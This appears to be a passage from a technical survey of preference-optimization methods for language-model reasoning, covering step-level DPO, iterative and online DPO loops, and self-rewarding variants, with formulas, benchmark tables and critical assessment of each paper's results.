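Here $m$ is again the DPO margin between the steps, and $V_w$ and $V_l$ are the scores after the chosen and rejected steps. In one of the paper's training examples, the model has to compute 64² − 36². The chosen step correctly finds that 64 + 36 = 100 and 64 − 36 = 28, and scores 0.934. The rejected step multiplies 100 by 28 and gets 1,400 instead of 2,800, and scores 0.258. With $\gamma$ at 1, the policy has to separate these steps by an extra 0.68, which raises the pair's gradient weight at the start of training from 0.50 to 0.66.

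The margin comes from the Stanford equation that relates a log-ratio to a reward plus the change in $V^*$. If preferences depend on the immediate reward of a step, the change in $V^*$ must be subtracted from the log-ratio, which produces the margin. But Yi and colleagues choose pairs by how promising the solution looks after each step. For such preferences, the log-ratio is already the right quantity and the margin should be zero, as in Step-DPO. Yi and colleagues also prove that their loss is equivalent to a form of on-policy reinforcement learning, but the reward in the proof is a ratio of model probabilities and does not depend on whether the answer is correct.

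The evidence for the margin is therefore experimental. On MATH500, the Qwen2.5-7B base model scored 60.0%, rising to 68.2% after fine-tuning and ordinary DPO. Step-level training gave 69.6% without a margin, 70.1% with a fixed margin and 71.0% with the variable margin. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the three step-level versions scored 48.8%, 49.2% and 51.2%, in the same order. The variable margin added 1.4 points on Qwen and 2.4 on Llama over no margin, or 7 and 12 of the 500 problems. A second round of sampling and training added another 1.2 points on Qwen.

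### Combining three sizes of comparison

*MDPO* (Lin, 2025), from the Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications, combines about 30,000 training pairs of three types: whole solutions, solutions from a doubtful step onwards, and single steps with a calculation error. It uses SimPO's loss for all three.

Lin finds doubtful steps by sampling continuations from each point and marking any step after which the error rate rises. This is Math-Shepherd's idea with a loose threshold, because random variation alone will often raise the rate a little. Lin uses GPT-4 to find and correct the first calculation error, a practice that Lai and colleagues had found less effective than using the model's own steps.

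On MATH, Qwen2-7B-Instruct scored 54.2% before training, 54.6% with DPO, 54.9% with SimPO, 55.1% with Step-DPO and 56.5% with MDPO. Lin says the middle type of comparison contributes most, but in the ablation on school word problems, comparing whole solutions added 0.8 points, the middle type 0.7 and comparing single steps 0.2.

Training on single steps helped more on a version of the word problems with larger numbers. There, training on calculation errors alone raised the score from 42.1% to 45.5%, compared with 42.9% for Step-DPO. Some of the training pairs came from problems that Lin had altered in the same way, so the training closely matched the test.

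### What later papers took from the Step-DPO dataset

Lai and colleagues released their 10,000 pairs, and two later teams built on them. Xu and colleagues in Singapore used the problems from these pairs to train Full-Step-DPO but discarded GPT-4's step labels. They used the complete pairs only to train a Step-DPO baseline.

*Subtle Errors in Reasoning* (Xu, Yu and colleagues, 2024), from the Hong Kong Polytechnic University and Huawei, also uses about 9,000 problems from the dataset, without their solutions, and keeps Step-DPO's loss. In the paper's analysis of a Qwen2 model, about three quarters of errors were small slips within a step, such as a miscalculation or a dropped term. Its method, RISE, therefore prompts the model to introduce errors into its own correct steps by replacing, swapping or deleting around ten tokens, then pairs each original step with its altered copy.

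Training on such nearly identical pairs can lower the probability of the correct text, a problem called likelihood displacement. RISE therefore adds a fine-tuning term that applies only when the correct text is less probable than under the reference model.

RISE raised Qwen2-7B-Instruct from 52.2% to 59.9% on MATH, the largest gain of any method in this group. The gain shrank to 1.0 point on the 72-billion-parameter version, which still solved four of 30 AIME problems. The RISE paper, from a Hong Kong team, compares the 59.9% with 55.8% for Step-DPO and says both used the same underlying model. But Step-DPO's figure comes from a differently fine-tuned version of Qwen2, so the gap can't be attributed to the methods alone.

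Both teams mainly reused a selection of the dataset's problems, most of which came from two older collections, MetaMath and AQuA. Step-DPO's loss stayed in use longer than its labels, which record where each solution first went wrong. These labels took the most work to produce, but they were reused only in a baseline.

### Objections to step-level pairs

These methods all need a way to tell good steps from bad. GPT-4 and process reward models both make mistakes, though process reward models are cheaper. Yi and colleagues tested their reward model on 545,990 solutions, treating a solution as wrong if any step scored below 0.5. It flagged 92.5% of the solutions with wrong answers, but also about 30% of those with right answers. Requiring a large gap between scores removes some of this noise. Yi and colleagues also acknowledge that the reward model may become unreliable as the policy changes,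 because they never update it.

Step-Controlled DPO needs no judge because it relies on final answers, and RISE needs none because it creates the errors itself. The drawback of both methods is that mistakes made at high temperature or on request may not be ones the model would normally make.

The need for clean steps is a more serious limitation. Lai and colleagues force the model to number its steps. Lu and colleagues drop any correct solution that contains words such as "error" or "apologies", and say that their method isn't very effective on solutions written purely in code. Newer reasoning models instead write long passages in which they try an idea, notice a problem and go back.

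The first error in a solution may do no harm if the model later corrects it. For example, a model might write "4 × (12 − 4) = 32", remark that 32 is more than a dozen, and correct itself. Step-DPO would not collect this solution, because the answer is right, so it would never teach the model to make the correction. If a similar solution ended in a wrong answer for some other reason, Step-DPO would penalize the early slip instead of the later mistake that caused the wrong answer. Labels based on the chance of success work better here, since a slip that the model usually repairs keeps a high score. But these experiments provide little evidence about long reasoning, because Yi and colleagues capped test solutions at 2,048 tokens, and Lu and colleagues trained most of their models on texts of up to 1,024.

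The remaining alternative is to reward only the final answer, as GRPO can, and let reinforcement learning work out which steps help. Over many attempts at the same problem, helpful steps should appear more often in the successful ones. Yi and colleagues object that this requires constant sampling during training, uses a lot of memory and is unstable. The two approaches can also be combined, since Step-DPO added its 1.5 points to DeepSeekMath-RL, which had already been trained with GRPO. However, Yi and colleagues' main results include no GRPO run from the same starting model, and their own method also takes a lot of computation. It makes 64 passes through a tree for each of 10,000 problems, then runs a 7-billion-parameter scorer over every step.

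## Iterative and online variants

Step-DPO and most of the other methods described so far use a fixed set of preference pairs throughout training. Iterative and online variants keep the DPO loss, or something close to it, but generate new pairs as the policy changes.

### Offline, iterative and online training

| Setting | Who writes the responses | Who labels them | When new pairs arrive |
|---|---|---|---|
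| Offline | Any models or people, before training | Any judge, before training | Never |
| Iterative | The policy, at the start of each round | A reward model, an answer checker or people, between rounds | Every round, usually thousands at a time |
| Online | The current policy | An automatic judge, during training | Every update, or nearly every one |

*Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) calls training between offline and online "semi-online". Its review of earlier work reports much stronger results for iterative DPO than for offline DPO. It also cites a study in which semi-online training could outperform fully online training if the reference model was updated more often, so fresher pairs aren't always better.

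Xiong, Dong and colleagues (2023), by contrast, call training online in *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* only if the original judge, ideally people, can keep providing new labels. By that definition, PPO with a fixed reward model is offline, even though the policy keeps writing new responses.

### The loop

Most iterative methods follow the same steps:

1. **Sample.** The current policy writes several responses to each prompt, typically between 2 and 16.
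2. **Score.** A reward model ranks them, or a checker compares their final answers with the known one.
3. **Pair.** The developers match good responses with bad ones and drop prompts that give no contrast.
4. **Train.** They run DPO on the new pairs, sometimes mixed with the old ones.
5. **Set the reference.** They keep the original reference model or replace it with the newly trained policy, then return to step 1.

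The choice in step 5 changes what the loop is aiming for. Suppose the reward stays the same and each round reaches its ideal policy exactly. If every round takes the last policy as its reference, then after $k$ rounds

$$\pi_k(y \mid x) \propto \pi_0(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\Big(\frac{k}{\beta}\, r(x,y)\Big)$$

Replacing the reference model with the latest policy after each round has the same effect, over $k$ rounds, as dividing beta by $k$. If beta is 0.1 and one response scores half a point higher than another, one round multiplies its probability relative to the other by about 150, and three rounds multiply it by about 3 million. Xiong and colleagues therefore keep the original reference model throughout. Many later methods replace it and rely on stopping after two or three rounds to limit the effect.

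### Why fresh pairs help, and what they cost

DPO learns very little from a fixed dataset about responses outside it. In principle, it would need infinite data covering every possible response to be sure of finding the ideal policy. In practice, the policy can move far from the starting model. Dong, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF Workflow*, cite an Anthropic experiment in which the average ratio of the policy's probabilities to the starting model's passed $e^{25}$, or about 70 billion. Pairs sampled from the starting model would almost never include responses with ratios that high.

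RSO, an earlier method, aims to sample directly from the ideal policy by drawing responses from the starting model and rejecting most of them. If the best response scores one point above a typical one and beta is 0.1, the chance of keeping a typical response is $e^{-10}$, about one in 22,000. Xiong and colleagues split the process into stages, each starting from the policy that the previous stage produced. With 11 stages, the chance of keeping a typical response rises to about 40% at each stage.

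Iterative training requires more computation than offline DPO, and a judge must be available throughout. With 16 responses per prompt, sampling can easily take longer than training. The judge's mistakes also enter the next round's data, where the policy can learn them. The loop keeps DPO's memory savings, since sampling, scoring and training can run one after another on the same machines.

### Iterative learning under a KL constraint

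Xiong and colleagues supplied the theory in December 2023. They assume Bradley–Terry preferences and a reward that is a weighted sum of $d$ features of the prompt and response. Each round fits the reward to all the comparisons so far and uses two policies to collect more. The main policy maximizes the estimated reward minus the usual KL penalty. The second policy is chosen to produce responses whose reward, relative to the main policy's, is most uncertain, but it differs from the main policy only as much as the expected information justifies.

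They prove that some round produces a policy within $\varepsilon$ of the best one, and that the number of comparisons needed grows roughly as $d^2/\varepsilon^2$. Halving the gap therefore takes about four times as many comparisons. The guarantee covers the best round, which is not necessarily the last, so developers still need a validation set to choose a round. If the original data already covers the good responses well, the second policy can be the reference model.

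Nobody can calculate the required uncertainty exactly for a large neural network, so the practical versions use substitutes that the theorem doesn't cover, such as taking the best of several sampled responses.

The first experiment used a 3-billion-parameter model and prompts from the Helpful and Harmless dataset, with a 13-billion-parameter reward model in place of human judges. Offline DPO used 77,000 labelled pairs. Iterative DPO used 25,000 of those pairs and applied the remaining 52,000 labels to new responses over three rounds.

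| Method | New labels during training | Reward, same kind of prompt | Reward, other prompts | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | No | 2.15 | 1.71 | 241 |
| RSO | No | 2.25 | 1.89 | 275 |
| RSO in stages | No | 2.59 | 2.41 | 240 |
| Iterative DPO | Yes | 2.67 | 2.46 | 263 |

RSO in stages (third row) used only a reward model trained on the original labels, yet it achieved about 85% of iterative DPO's improvement over DPO, with responses no longer than DPO's. Fresh responses therefore seem to matter much more than fresh labels. The stand-in judge also graded the results, which favours any method that optimizes for it, but the results were similar when GPT-4 judged 100 prompts, with iterative DPO winning 42 comparisons against DPO, losing 13 and tying 45.

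A larger test started from Zephyr, a fine-tuned version of Mistral-7B. After three rounds, the model won 30.5% of comparisons on AlpacaEval 2, but only 24.2% after correction for length. It had also learned the reward model's bias toward long answers, which is why later methods often add a length penalty.

Dong and colleagues turned the theory into a recipe with public code, data and models. Since open-source developers can't afford a steady supply of human labels, they trained two models on public preference datasets to judge responses. One scores each response separately. The other reads both responses and predicts which is better, and their order was shuffled in training to prevent a bias towards either position. On RewardBench, which tests such models, the two were close on ordinary chat, but the second picked the better response on 94.7% of reasoning questions, compared with 86.4% for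 the first.

The 2023 paper is American by its first-listed author, its corresponding authors and two of its three joint first authors, although several of the people involved have ties to the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology. Xiong and Tong Zhang, the corresponding authors, list the University of Illinois. Xiong shares first authorship with Hanze Dong, who was at Salesforce, and Chenlu Ye, who was at the Hong Kong university. Han Zhong worked on the paper as an intern there. The paper would count as Chinese only if one joint first author in Hong Kong were enough. The 2024 recipe is more clearly American, as all its authors were at Salesforce or Illinois.

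### The Western baseline for reasoning

Meta's *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization* (IRPO) applied the loop to reasoning in April 2024. The model generates several solutions to each problem, and each pair contains one solution with the right answer and one with a wrong answer. The loss adds a term that raises the probability of the chosen solution, to guard against likelihood displacement. Accuracy on GSM8K rose from 55.6% to 81.6% before the gains levelled off. Google's online AI feedback, from the same year, moved closer to fully online training by having a language model label pairs of fresh responses during training.

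The loop, the correctness test and the extra term therefore all predate the main Chinese methods. The Chinese groups mostly changed how pairs are made in step 3.

### UPO: filtering pairs by uncertainty

A reward model's errors can compound in iterative training, because each round trains on the mistakes of the previous one. *Self-Evolutionary Large Language Models through Uncertainty-Enhanced Preference Optimization* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) adds a second check on the reward model's judgments. The method, UPO, comes from Meituan, with one author also at the Harbin Institute of Technology.

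The policy writes at least four responses to each prompt and a reward model ranks them. UPO keeps only pairs with a chosen response from the top half and a rejected one from the bottom half, so six responses give nine pairs instead of 15. An estimator then reads each pair and predicts the probability $p$ that the label is right. It does this ten times with dropout, which switches off random parts of the network, and UPO measures how much the predictions disagree:

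$$G = H\Big(\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} p_t\Big) - \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} H(p_t)$$

Here $H$ is the entropy of a yes-or-no prediction, and $T$ is 10. If half the predictions are 0.9 and half are 0.1, $G$ is about 0.37, and UPO is unlikely to treat the pair as reliable. $G$ measures only whether the estimator's predictions are consistent, so it is zero if all ten are 0.9. It is also zero if all ten are 0.5, which indicates a toss-up, or if all ten are 0.1, which indicates that the label is probably wrong.

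UPO trains mostly on reliable pairs, with a few unreliable ones. Its loss mixes DPO on the recorded label with DPO on the reversed label, giving the reversed one a weight of $\alpha = 1/(P+1)$, where $P$ is the pair's sampling probability. The printed formula can't be right, because $P$ is at most 1, so $\alpha$ is never below one half and training would lean towards the rejected answer on every pair. The reported gains suggest that the code differs from the printed formula.

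On AlpacaEval 2, Zephyr-7B's length-corrected win rate was 5.8% after fine-tuning, 9.1% after DPO and 13.0% after UPO. UPO without the estimator reached 10.8%, so filtering with the estimator accounts for more than half of UPO's lead over DPO. One DPO run on all the collected pairs reached 12.0%, so training in rounds added only one percentage point. UPO won 69.9%, 71.5% and 70.2% of direct comparisons with the fine-tuned model after its first, second and third rounds, so it did not improve after the second.

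Wang and colleagues also used three sets of 200 pairs to check how many wrong labels each filter let through. UPO's filter beat random selection by more than 20 percentage points, but was only about three points better than the simple rule of taking the pair with the largest reward gap.

The step-level version starts from the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2 model that Lai and colleagues had trained with Step-DPO. It judges steps without using the correct answers, to simulate unsolved problems. On MATH it scored 56.0%, 56.3% and 56.1% over three rounds, against 55.8% for Step-DPO, so its best round solved 25 more problems out of 5,000. Without the estimator to filter pairs, the score fell to 54.7%, below that of the starting model. This drop is better evidence for filtering than the small gain is.

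Li, Liu and colleagues take a related approach in *Uncertainty-Aware Iterative Preference Optimization for Enhanced LLM Reasoning*, choosing new pairs according to what the model has learned well, learned wrongly or not learned yet.

### PCPO: choosing the closest match

When a checker supplies the labels, each problem may have dozens of valid pairs. For example, eight right and eight wrong solutions give 64 pairs. In *Probability-Consistent Preference Optimization for Enhanced LLM Reasoning*, Yang, Ren and colleagues (2025) ask which pairs to use. Their method, PCPO, comes from the Chinese University of Hong Kong and SenseTime, a Chinese AI company.

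For each wrong solution, PCPO finds the correct solutions that need the fewest edits to match it. It then aligns the tokens that each pair of solutions shares. The policy gives each shared token a probability in each solution, and the token's score is the smaller probability divided by the larger. If "12" has a probability of 0.8 in one solution and 0.4 in the other, it scores 0.5. The pair's score $s$ is the sum of its token scores divided by the length of the wrong solution, and PCPO picks the correct solution with the highest $s$. The loss is the IRPO loss multiplied by $s$.

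This is closer to a measure of similarity than of a solution's internal logical coherence, which is how Yang and colleagues describe it. Tokens that the solutions don't share add nothing, and two solutions can share a flawed argument as easily as a sound one. Similar pairs isolate the mistake, but they are also the most prone to likelihood displacement, so the extra likelihood term is important.

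The team sampled 16 solutions per problem, used 15,000 problems in each of two rounds, and trained on eight A800 GPUs. The scores are for MATH500 after the second round. ScPO, the other baseline, uses the most common final answer as the preferred response and the rarest as the rejected one.

| Starting model | Before | IRPO | ScPO | PCPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 30.8 | 30.6 | 32.2 | 33.2 |
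| Mathstral-7B | 57.2 | 58.4 | 60.4 | 61.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 76.4 | 77.6 | 76.8 | 78.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct | 81.0 | 79.8 | 80.8 | 81.4 |

PCPO beats the better baseline in every comparison, but by only two to seven problems out of 500. The choice of pairs explains only part of its lead. When the team trained Llama with the plain DPO loss on each method's pairs, it scored 31.8 with PCPO's pairs, 31.6 with ScPO's and 30.0 with IRPO's. The strongest starting model solved two more problems after the whole procedure.

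### Iterative DPO in place of reinforcement learning

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek showed with its R1 model that GRPO could greatly improve mathematical reasoning. GRPO's heavy use of compute led other groups to look for less demanding methods. Iterative DPO was an obvious candidate because a checker can label solutions automatically. Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2025), in a project led by Xiong and Tong Zhang, applied it to Qwen2.5-Math-7B in February. Tu, Lin and colleagues (2025), at the Institute of Automation of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, also studied iterative DPO in *Enhancing LLM Reasoning with Iterative DPO*, again citing the computing demands of reinforcement learning.

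*Sample-efficient LLM Optimization with Reset Replay* (2025) compared models with the same 7-billion-parameter base and similar limits on data. DPO-VP, from the Institute of Automation, averaged 46.9 on mathematics tests, and Simple-RL-Zero, trained with reinforcement learning, averaged 45.7. Iterative DPO combined with LoRR, the paper's own method, averaged 42.1, 46.2 and 47.8 over three rounds, using 8,000 pairs and two days on a single A100 GPU. The gain in the third round was less than half the gain in the second.

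Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026), from the Harbin Institute of Technology's Shenzhen campus, Huawei and Tsinghua, give the fullest account of how the computation is used in *Mining or Synthesis?*. They argue that sampling many solutions to a hard problem mainly turns up lucky guesses. Suppose a checker passes 5% of flawed solutions. About 5% of the passing solutions are flawed if half of all solutions pass, but about 79% are flawed if only one in 16 passes. Human experts found the same pattern in real data, where 28% of passing solutions were flawed when two attempts were enough to get both a pass and a failure, and 49% were flawed when it took five to eight.

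PACE samples two solutions to each problem. If one is right, they form a pair. If both are wrong, PACE gives the model its own attempt and the correct answer, and the model writes a corrected solution. PACE then removes the final answer from the corrected solution and keeps the solution only if the model can recover the answer from the reasoning. The table gives average scores on five mathematics tests after four rounds, with relative processing time per problem in brackets.

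| Starting model | Before | DPO, 2 samples | DPO, 16 samples | PACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 17.9 | 21.7 (0.8) | 20.7 (4.0) | 22.2 (0.8) |
| Qwen3-4B | 55.2 | 56.7 (0.9) | 57.8 (5.2) | 57.5 (1.0) |
| Qwen3-8B | 54.6 | 56.7 (1.4) | 56.9 (7.2) | 57.6 (1.7) |

Rao and colleagues emphasize that PACE matches 16-sample DPO with about a fifth of the compute. Most of that saving comes from drawing fewer samples, since plain DPO with two samples uses just as little compute and comes within a point of PACE on every model. PACE's corrections add 0.5 to 0.9 points.

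The corrections are worth more when the answer key is unreliable. The team replaced a fifth of the correct answers with "0" and trained Llama again:

| Method | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, 2 samples | 20.0 | 19.1 | 16.8 | 12.7 |
| DPO, 16 samples | 19.5 | 20.3 | 20.8 | 19.1 |
| PACE | 18.3 | 19.1 | 20.1 | 20.4 |

Only PACE was still improving in the fourth round. Two-sample DPO did far worse than 16-sample DPO, which doesn't fit the team's warning about large samples very well. Even with clean labels, 16-sample DPO fell from 21.5 in the first round to 20.7 in the fourth, so more rounds don't always improve results.

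These results don't show that iterative DPO can replace reinforcement learning in general. The Qwen3 models had already been through heavy reinforcement learning, and the team switched off their long reasoning, so those runs test iterative DPO as a supplement. The one direct comparison with GRPO used a model of 0.6 billion parameters. With long reasoning on, DPO's best average was 40.6 and GRPO's was 34.8. The gap is large, but a result from such a small model is weak evidence about the larger models that people pay to train with GRPO.

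*A Survey on Large Language Models for Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) counters that DPO saves computation but gives up the exploration and adaptability of true reinforcement learning. Fresh sampling can restore some of the exploration but not all of it, because a policy that gets new data three or four times has much less opportunity to learn from the new solutions it finds than one that samples at every step.

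## Self-rewarding variants

Most iterative methods need something outside the policy, such as a reward model or an answer key, to label its responses. In self-rewarding methods, the policy labels them itself. In each round it generates several responses, labels them, and trains on those labels, usually with DPO. Outside supervision, such as worked examples of judging, can enter only before the loop starts.

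Developers can use a model to evaluate its own responses in three ways. They can prompt it to score one response or choose the better of two. They can compute its implicit reward, beta times the DPO log-ratio, without prompting it for a judgment. Or they can sample many solutions to one problem and treat the most common final answer as correct. *SeRL* (2025) uses this vote as the reward in reinforcement learning, so that a single response can match the answer a vote over many would give. ScPO uses the same vote to build DPO pairs.

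These judgements can conflict. Suppose five of eight solutions to the apple problem repeat the misreading and end in 94 dollars, while three reach the correct 46. A majority vote would reward 94, but a written evaluation might still correct the misreading, since Ben picks 4 less than a dozen.

### Meta's original loop

The Chinese papers extend a method from Meta and New York University. In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Llama 2 70B on 3,200 examples of following instructions and 1,630 examples of judging. The model then wrote four responses to each new prompt and scored each response out of five, three times. The responses with the highest and lowest average scores formed a preference pair. The first of the paper's three iterations was the supervised fine-tuning, so only the other two used DPO.

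| Model | AlpacaEval 2 win rate (%) | Judge's agreement with people (%) | GSM8K (%) | Average answer length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M1, fine-tuned | 9.9 | 78.7 | 60.3 | 1,092 |
| M2, one round of DPO | 15.4 | 80.4 | 59.3 | 1,552 |
| M3, two rounds of DPO | 20.4 | 81.7 | 57.7 | 2,552 |

The paper became famous for the result in the third column: the model became a slightly better judge although neither DPO round contained new examples of judging. This raised the possibility that a policy and a judge could improve each other. The win rates are less impressive than they look, because they aren't corrected for length and the answers more than doubled in length. The model also got slightly worse at mathematics. Yuan and colleagues expected the improvement to level off in realistic settings.

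*Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024), a follow-up that also trains the model on pairs of its own judgments, tests the original self-rewarding method with length control on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Over four rounds, the length-corrected win rate rose from 22.9% to 26.9%, 30.4%, 34.9% and 35.5%. *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards* (2024), which labels pairs by implicit reward, reports that performance dropped in the third round, both with its own method and when written judgments were used to label the pairs.

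### Judging one step at a time

*Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Zhang, Liu et al., 2025) addresses the weakness of self-rewarding in mathematics by having the model judge single steps instead of whole solutions. The method counts as Chinese because the first author, who did the work as an intern at Microsoft Research Asia, and one of the two corresponding authors belong to Nanjing University.

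They argue that a model can compare two possible next steps more reliably than it can score a long solution out of five. With GPT-4o as the judge, agreement with human verdicts was 0.88 for step comparisons and 0.32 for scores. These figures exaggerate the difference in reliability, because a random guess between two steps is right half the time, while a random guess at a score is right much less often.

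The model first has to learn to judge steps, and the method relies on other models to prepare the training data. OpenAI's o1 split 28,889 worked solutions into numbered steps. For examples of judging, the team trained a process reward model on PRM800K, an existing set of step labels, and used it in a tree search to find good and bad steps. Then o1 compared these steps and explained its judgments. The team kept 4,679 comparisons in which o1 agreed with the reward model and gave the same judgment when the order of the steps was swapped.

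After fine-tuning on this data, the model makes its own pairs. Given a problem $x$ and the steps so far, it writes six candidates for the next step and compares each with the others. A candidate's score is the number of comparisons it wins:

$$\text{Score}(s_i) = \sum_{j \neq i} \mathbb{1}\big[s_i \text{ beats } s_j \mid x, s_{<k}\big]$$

The highest-scoring candidate becomes the next step of the solution, and it forms a preference pair with the lowest-scoring one. If all six candidates tie, the search goes back one step. Each step of a completed solution supplies a pair, and the model trains on these pairs with the Step-DPO loss.

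M0 is the base model, Qwen2.5-Math, and M1 is its fine-tuned version. Three rounds of search and training then produce M2, M3 and M4, using only 400, 800 and 1,200 problems. The scores below are averages over six mathematics tests, and the baseline is ordinary self-rewarding, which grades whole solutions.

| Model and unit judged | M0 | M1 | M2 | M3 | M4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, whole solutions | 36.1 | 51.9 | 50.2 | 51.1 | 53.1 |
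| 7B, steps | 36.1 | 51.3 | 53.8 | 54.2 | 55.7 |
| 72B, whole solutions | 48.6 | 57.1 | 58.7 | 58.5 | 55.8 |
| 72B, steps | 48.6 | 55.9 | 59.4 | 59.3 | 60.6 |

Most of the improvement comes from the initial fine-tuning. Three rounds of self-rewarding then add 4.4 points to the smaller model's average and 4.7 to that of the larger, 72-billion-parameter model. These averages give a 30-problem AIME exam the same weight as MATH. Eight more correct answers on two small competition tests account for about four fifths of the larger model's gain, while its MATH score rose by only one point. The smaller model's results are better evidence, because its MATH score rose from 69.5% to 73.3% when judging individual steps, compared with 69.0% to 70.2% when judging whole solutions.

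The models' judging hardly changed. On 500 held-out comparisons, the smaller model's accuracy was 92.8% at M1 and 92.2% at M4, and the larger model's was 95.6% at both. Zhang and colleagues conclude that judging recovers as mathematical ability grows, but the smaller model's recovery from M2 to M4 amounts to three comparisons. Unlike Meta's virtuous circle, this is closer to a fixed judge, trained largely on o1's verdicts, that improves a policy sharing its parameters.

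On MATH, the larger model also went from 8.4 steps per solution to 5.5, while the average step became more than 50% longer. This may be because comparing candidates one step at a time favours the one that gets further in that step.

### When the model's own judges disagree

A DPO-trained model provides two ways to judge a response, its written verdict and its implicit reward. *Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Zhou, Guo and colleagues, 2025) compares them. The team is from Fudan University in Shanghai, apart from one independent researcher.

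When Mistral-7B was trained by ordinary self-rewarding, its written judge and its implicit reward disagreed on about half of all pairs in every round, as often as they would by chance. They disagreed nearly as often on pairs the model had just trained on. On those pairs, the implicit reward mostly reproduces the written judge's labels from the previous round, so the written judge was contradicting its own recent verdicts.

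Their method, SCIR, trains the judges to agree. For two responses to a prompt, let $P$ be the implicit reward's probability that the first is better, and $Q$ the written judge's, averaged over two prompt templates and both orders. A judge counts as confident if it favours one response with a probability above 0.7:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{cons}} = \mathbb{1}[P \text{ confident}]\big(D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q\,\|\,\mathrm{sg}(P)) + H(Q)\big) + \mathbb{1}[Q \text{ confident}]\big(D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,\mathrm{sg}(Q)) + H(P)\big)$$

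The stop-gradient sg holds the more confident judge fixed while the other is updated, and the entropy $H$ discourages both from settling at 0.5. The DPO loss then applies only to pairs on which the judges currently agree. For example, if the implicit reward gives $P = 0.8$ and the written judge gives $Q = 0.6$, only the written judge is updated, and the pair is used for DPO training because both values favor the same response.

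Besides aligning the two probabilities, the loss pushes each judge towards certainty when the other is confident, whether or not their shared verdict is right. Its KL and entropy terms add up to $-Q\log P - (1-Q)\log(1-P)$, which for a $P$ of 0.8 keeps falling until $Q$ reaches 1.

The results are strong all the same. These are length-corrected AlpacaEval 2 win rates for Mistral-7B:

| Judge | Before | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
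|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written verdict | 10.7 | 12.6 | 11.4 | 10.7 |
| Implicit reward | 10.7 | 10.4 | 12.5 | 14.2 |
| Outside reward model | 10.2 | 12.1 | 14.1 | 15.9 |
| SCIR | 10.8 | 14.5 | 18.5 | 24.9 |

Surprisingly, a model judging its own responses beat a specialized reward model by nine points. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the outside model had not been trained on responses like these. But SCIR also used a length penalty and fresh labels at every training step, which the baselines lacked. In ablations of the third round only, removing the consistency loss reduced the 6.4-point gain by 2.2 points, and removing the selection of pairs reduced it by 2.5. Accuracy on GSM8K stayed at about 36% throughout.

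The most useful finding is that labels for RewardBench pairs were more accurate when both judges agreed than when either judge labeled alone. Developers can therefore use agreement as a filter even if they don't train for it.

An American-led method had used a similar check four months earlier. Wang, He and colleagues (2024), in *CREAM*, from the University of North Carolina with co-authors in Singapore and at Microsoft, compare one judge with its own past. The current model and the previous round's model each rank five responses by implicit reward. If they agree on eight of the ten possible pairs, the consistency $C$ is 0.8. Averaged over all prompts, $C$ sets how far to trust the labels:

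$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{CREAM}} = C\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(y_w, y_l) + (1-C)\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(y_l, y_w)$$

When $C$ is 0.8, the loss stops widening the reward margin at about 1.4, where the policy also prefers the chosen response with probability 0.8. On Llama-3, the average score across five reasoning and knowledge tests rose from 80.2 after fine-tuning to 83.4 with CREAM and 80.7 with plain self-rewarding. On the weaker Llama-2, plain self-rewarding cut the average from 49.4 to 40.1, while CREAM avoided this drop and raised the average slightly, to 50.5.

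### Chosen and rejected answers that grow alike

Better labels don't help much if the two answers in a pair are almost the same. In *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) found that as Llama-3.1-8B improved, its worst answers improved too, and the quality gap between chosen and rejected answers, as scored by GPT-4o-mini, shrank ninefold over four rounds. The first author and two of the three corresponding authors are at Peking University, and the third is at Tsinghua.

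The paper links the shrinking gap to the DPO gradient, which is proportional to the difference between the gradients of the log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected answers. If the network represents these answers by vectors $h_w$ and $h_l$, the size of that difference is at most a constant times $\|h_w - h_l\|$, so the gradient vanishes as the vectors converge. A vanishing gradient leaves the model unchanged, so this argument explains a plateau rather than a decline, although the paper calls the outcome a collapse. A more likely cause of decline is that the judge's label is close to random when the two answers are nearly equal.

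The fix takes the chosen and rejected responses from models at different stages of training. The current model and the original fine-tuned model each write seven responses, and the current model scores them all. The current model's best response becomes the chosen one, and the worst of all 14, usually from the original model, becomes the rejected one. DPO on these pairs produces a temporary "future" model, which writes seven more responses. The best of these replaces the chosen response if it scores higher. The current model is then trained on the improved pairs.

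Each round therefore needs two DPO runs, so the team compared two rounds with four rounds of ordinary self-rewarding:

| Starting model | Before | Self-rewarding | Temporal Self-Rewarding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 3.0 | 3.4 | 3.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8.7 | 19.9 | 27.9 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 20.0 | 35.6 | 38.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 11.5 | 21.5 | 34.0 |
| Mistral-7B | 12.7 | 25.5 | 30.6 |

The figures are length-corrected AlpacaEval 2 win rates for the best round. On the 8-billion-parameter Llama, four rounds with old rejected answers and no future model reached 25.7%, so most of the gain comes from the old rejected answers, the simpler half of the method. This complicates the case for fresh data, because the rejected answer in each pair is deliberately old. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the method only amplifies the gains from self-rewarding, and the smallest model gained almost nothing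 from either self-rewarding or this method.

### Learning from a judge no better than its pupil

The case for self-rewarding is that judging answers is easier than writing them. Suppose a model solves a problem half the time, and picks the right solution from a right-and-wrong pair 70% of the time. If it writes two solutions and keeps the one it prefers, it will be right 60% of the time, and DPO can train it towards those picks. The model can judge its own answers usefully without any extra knowledge, as long as it beats chance and its errors aren't all biased in the same direction.

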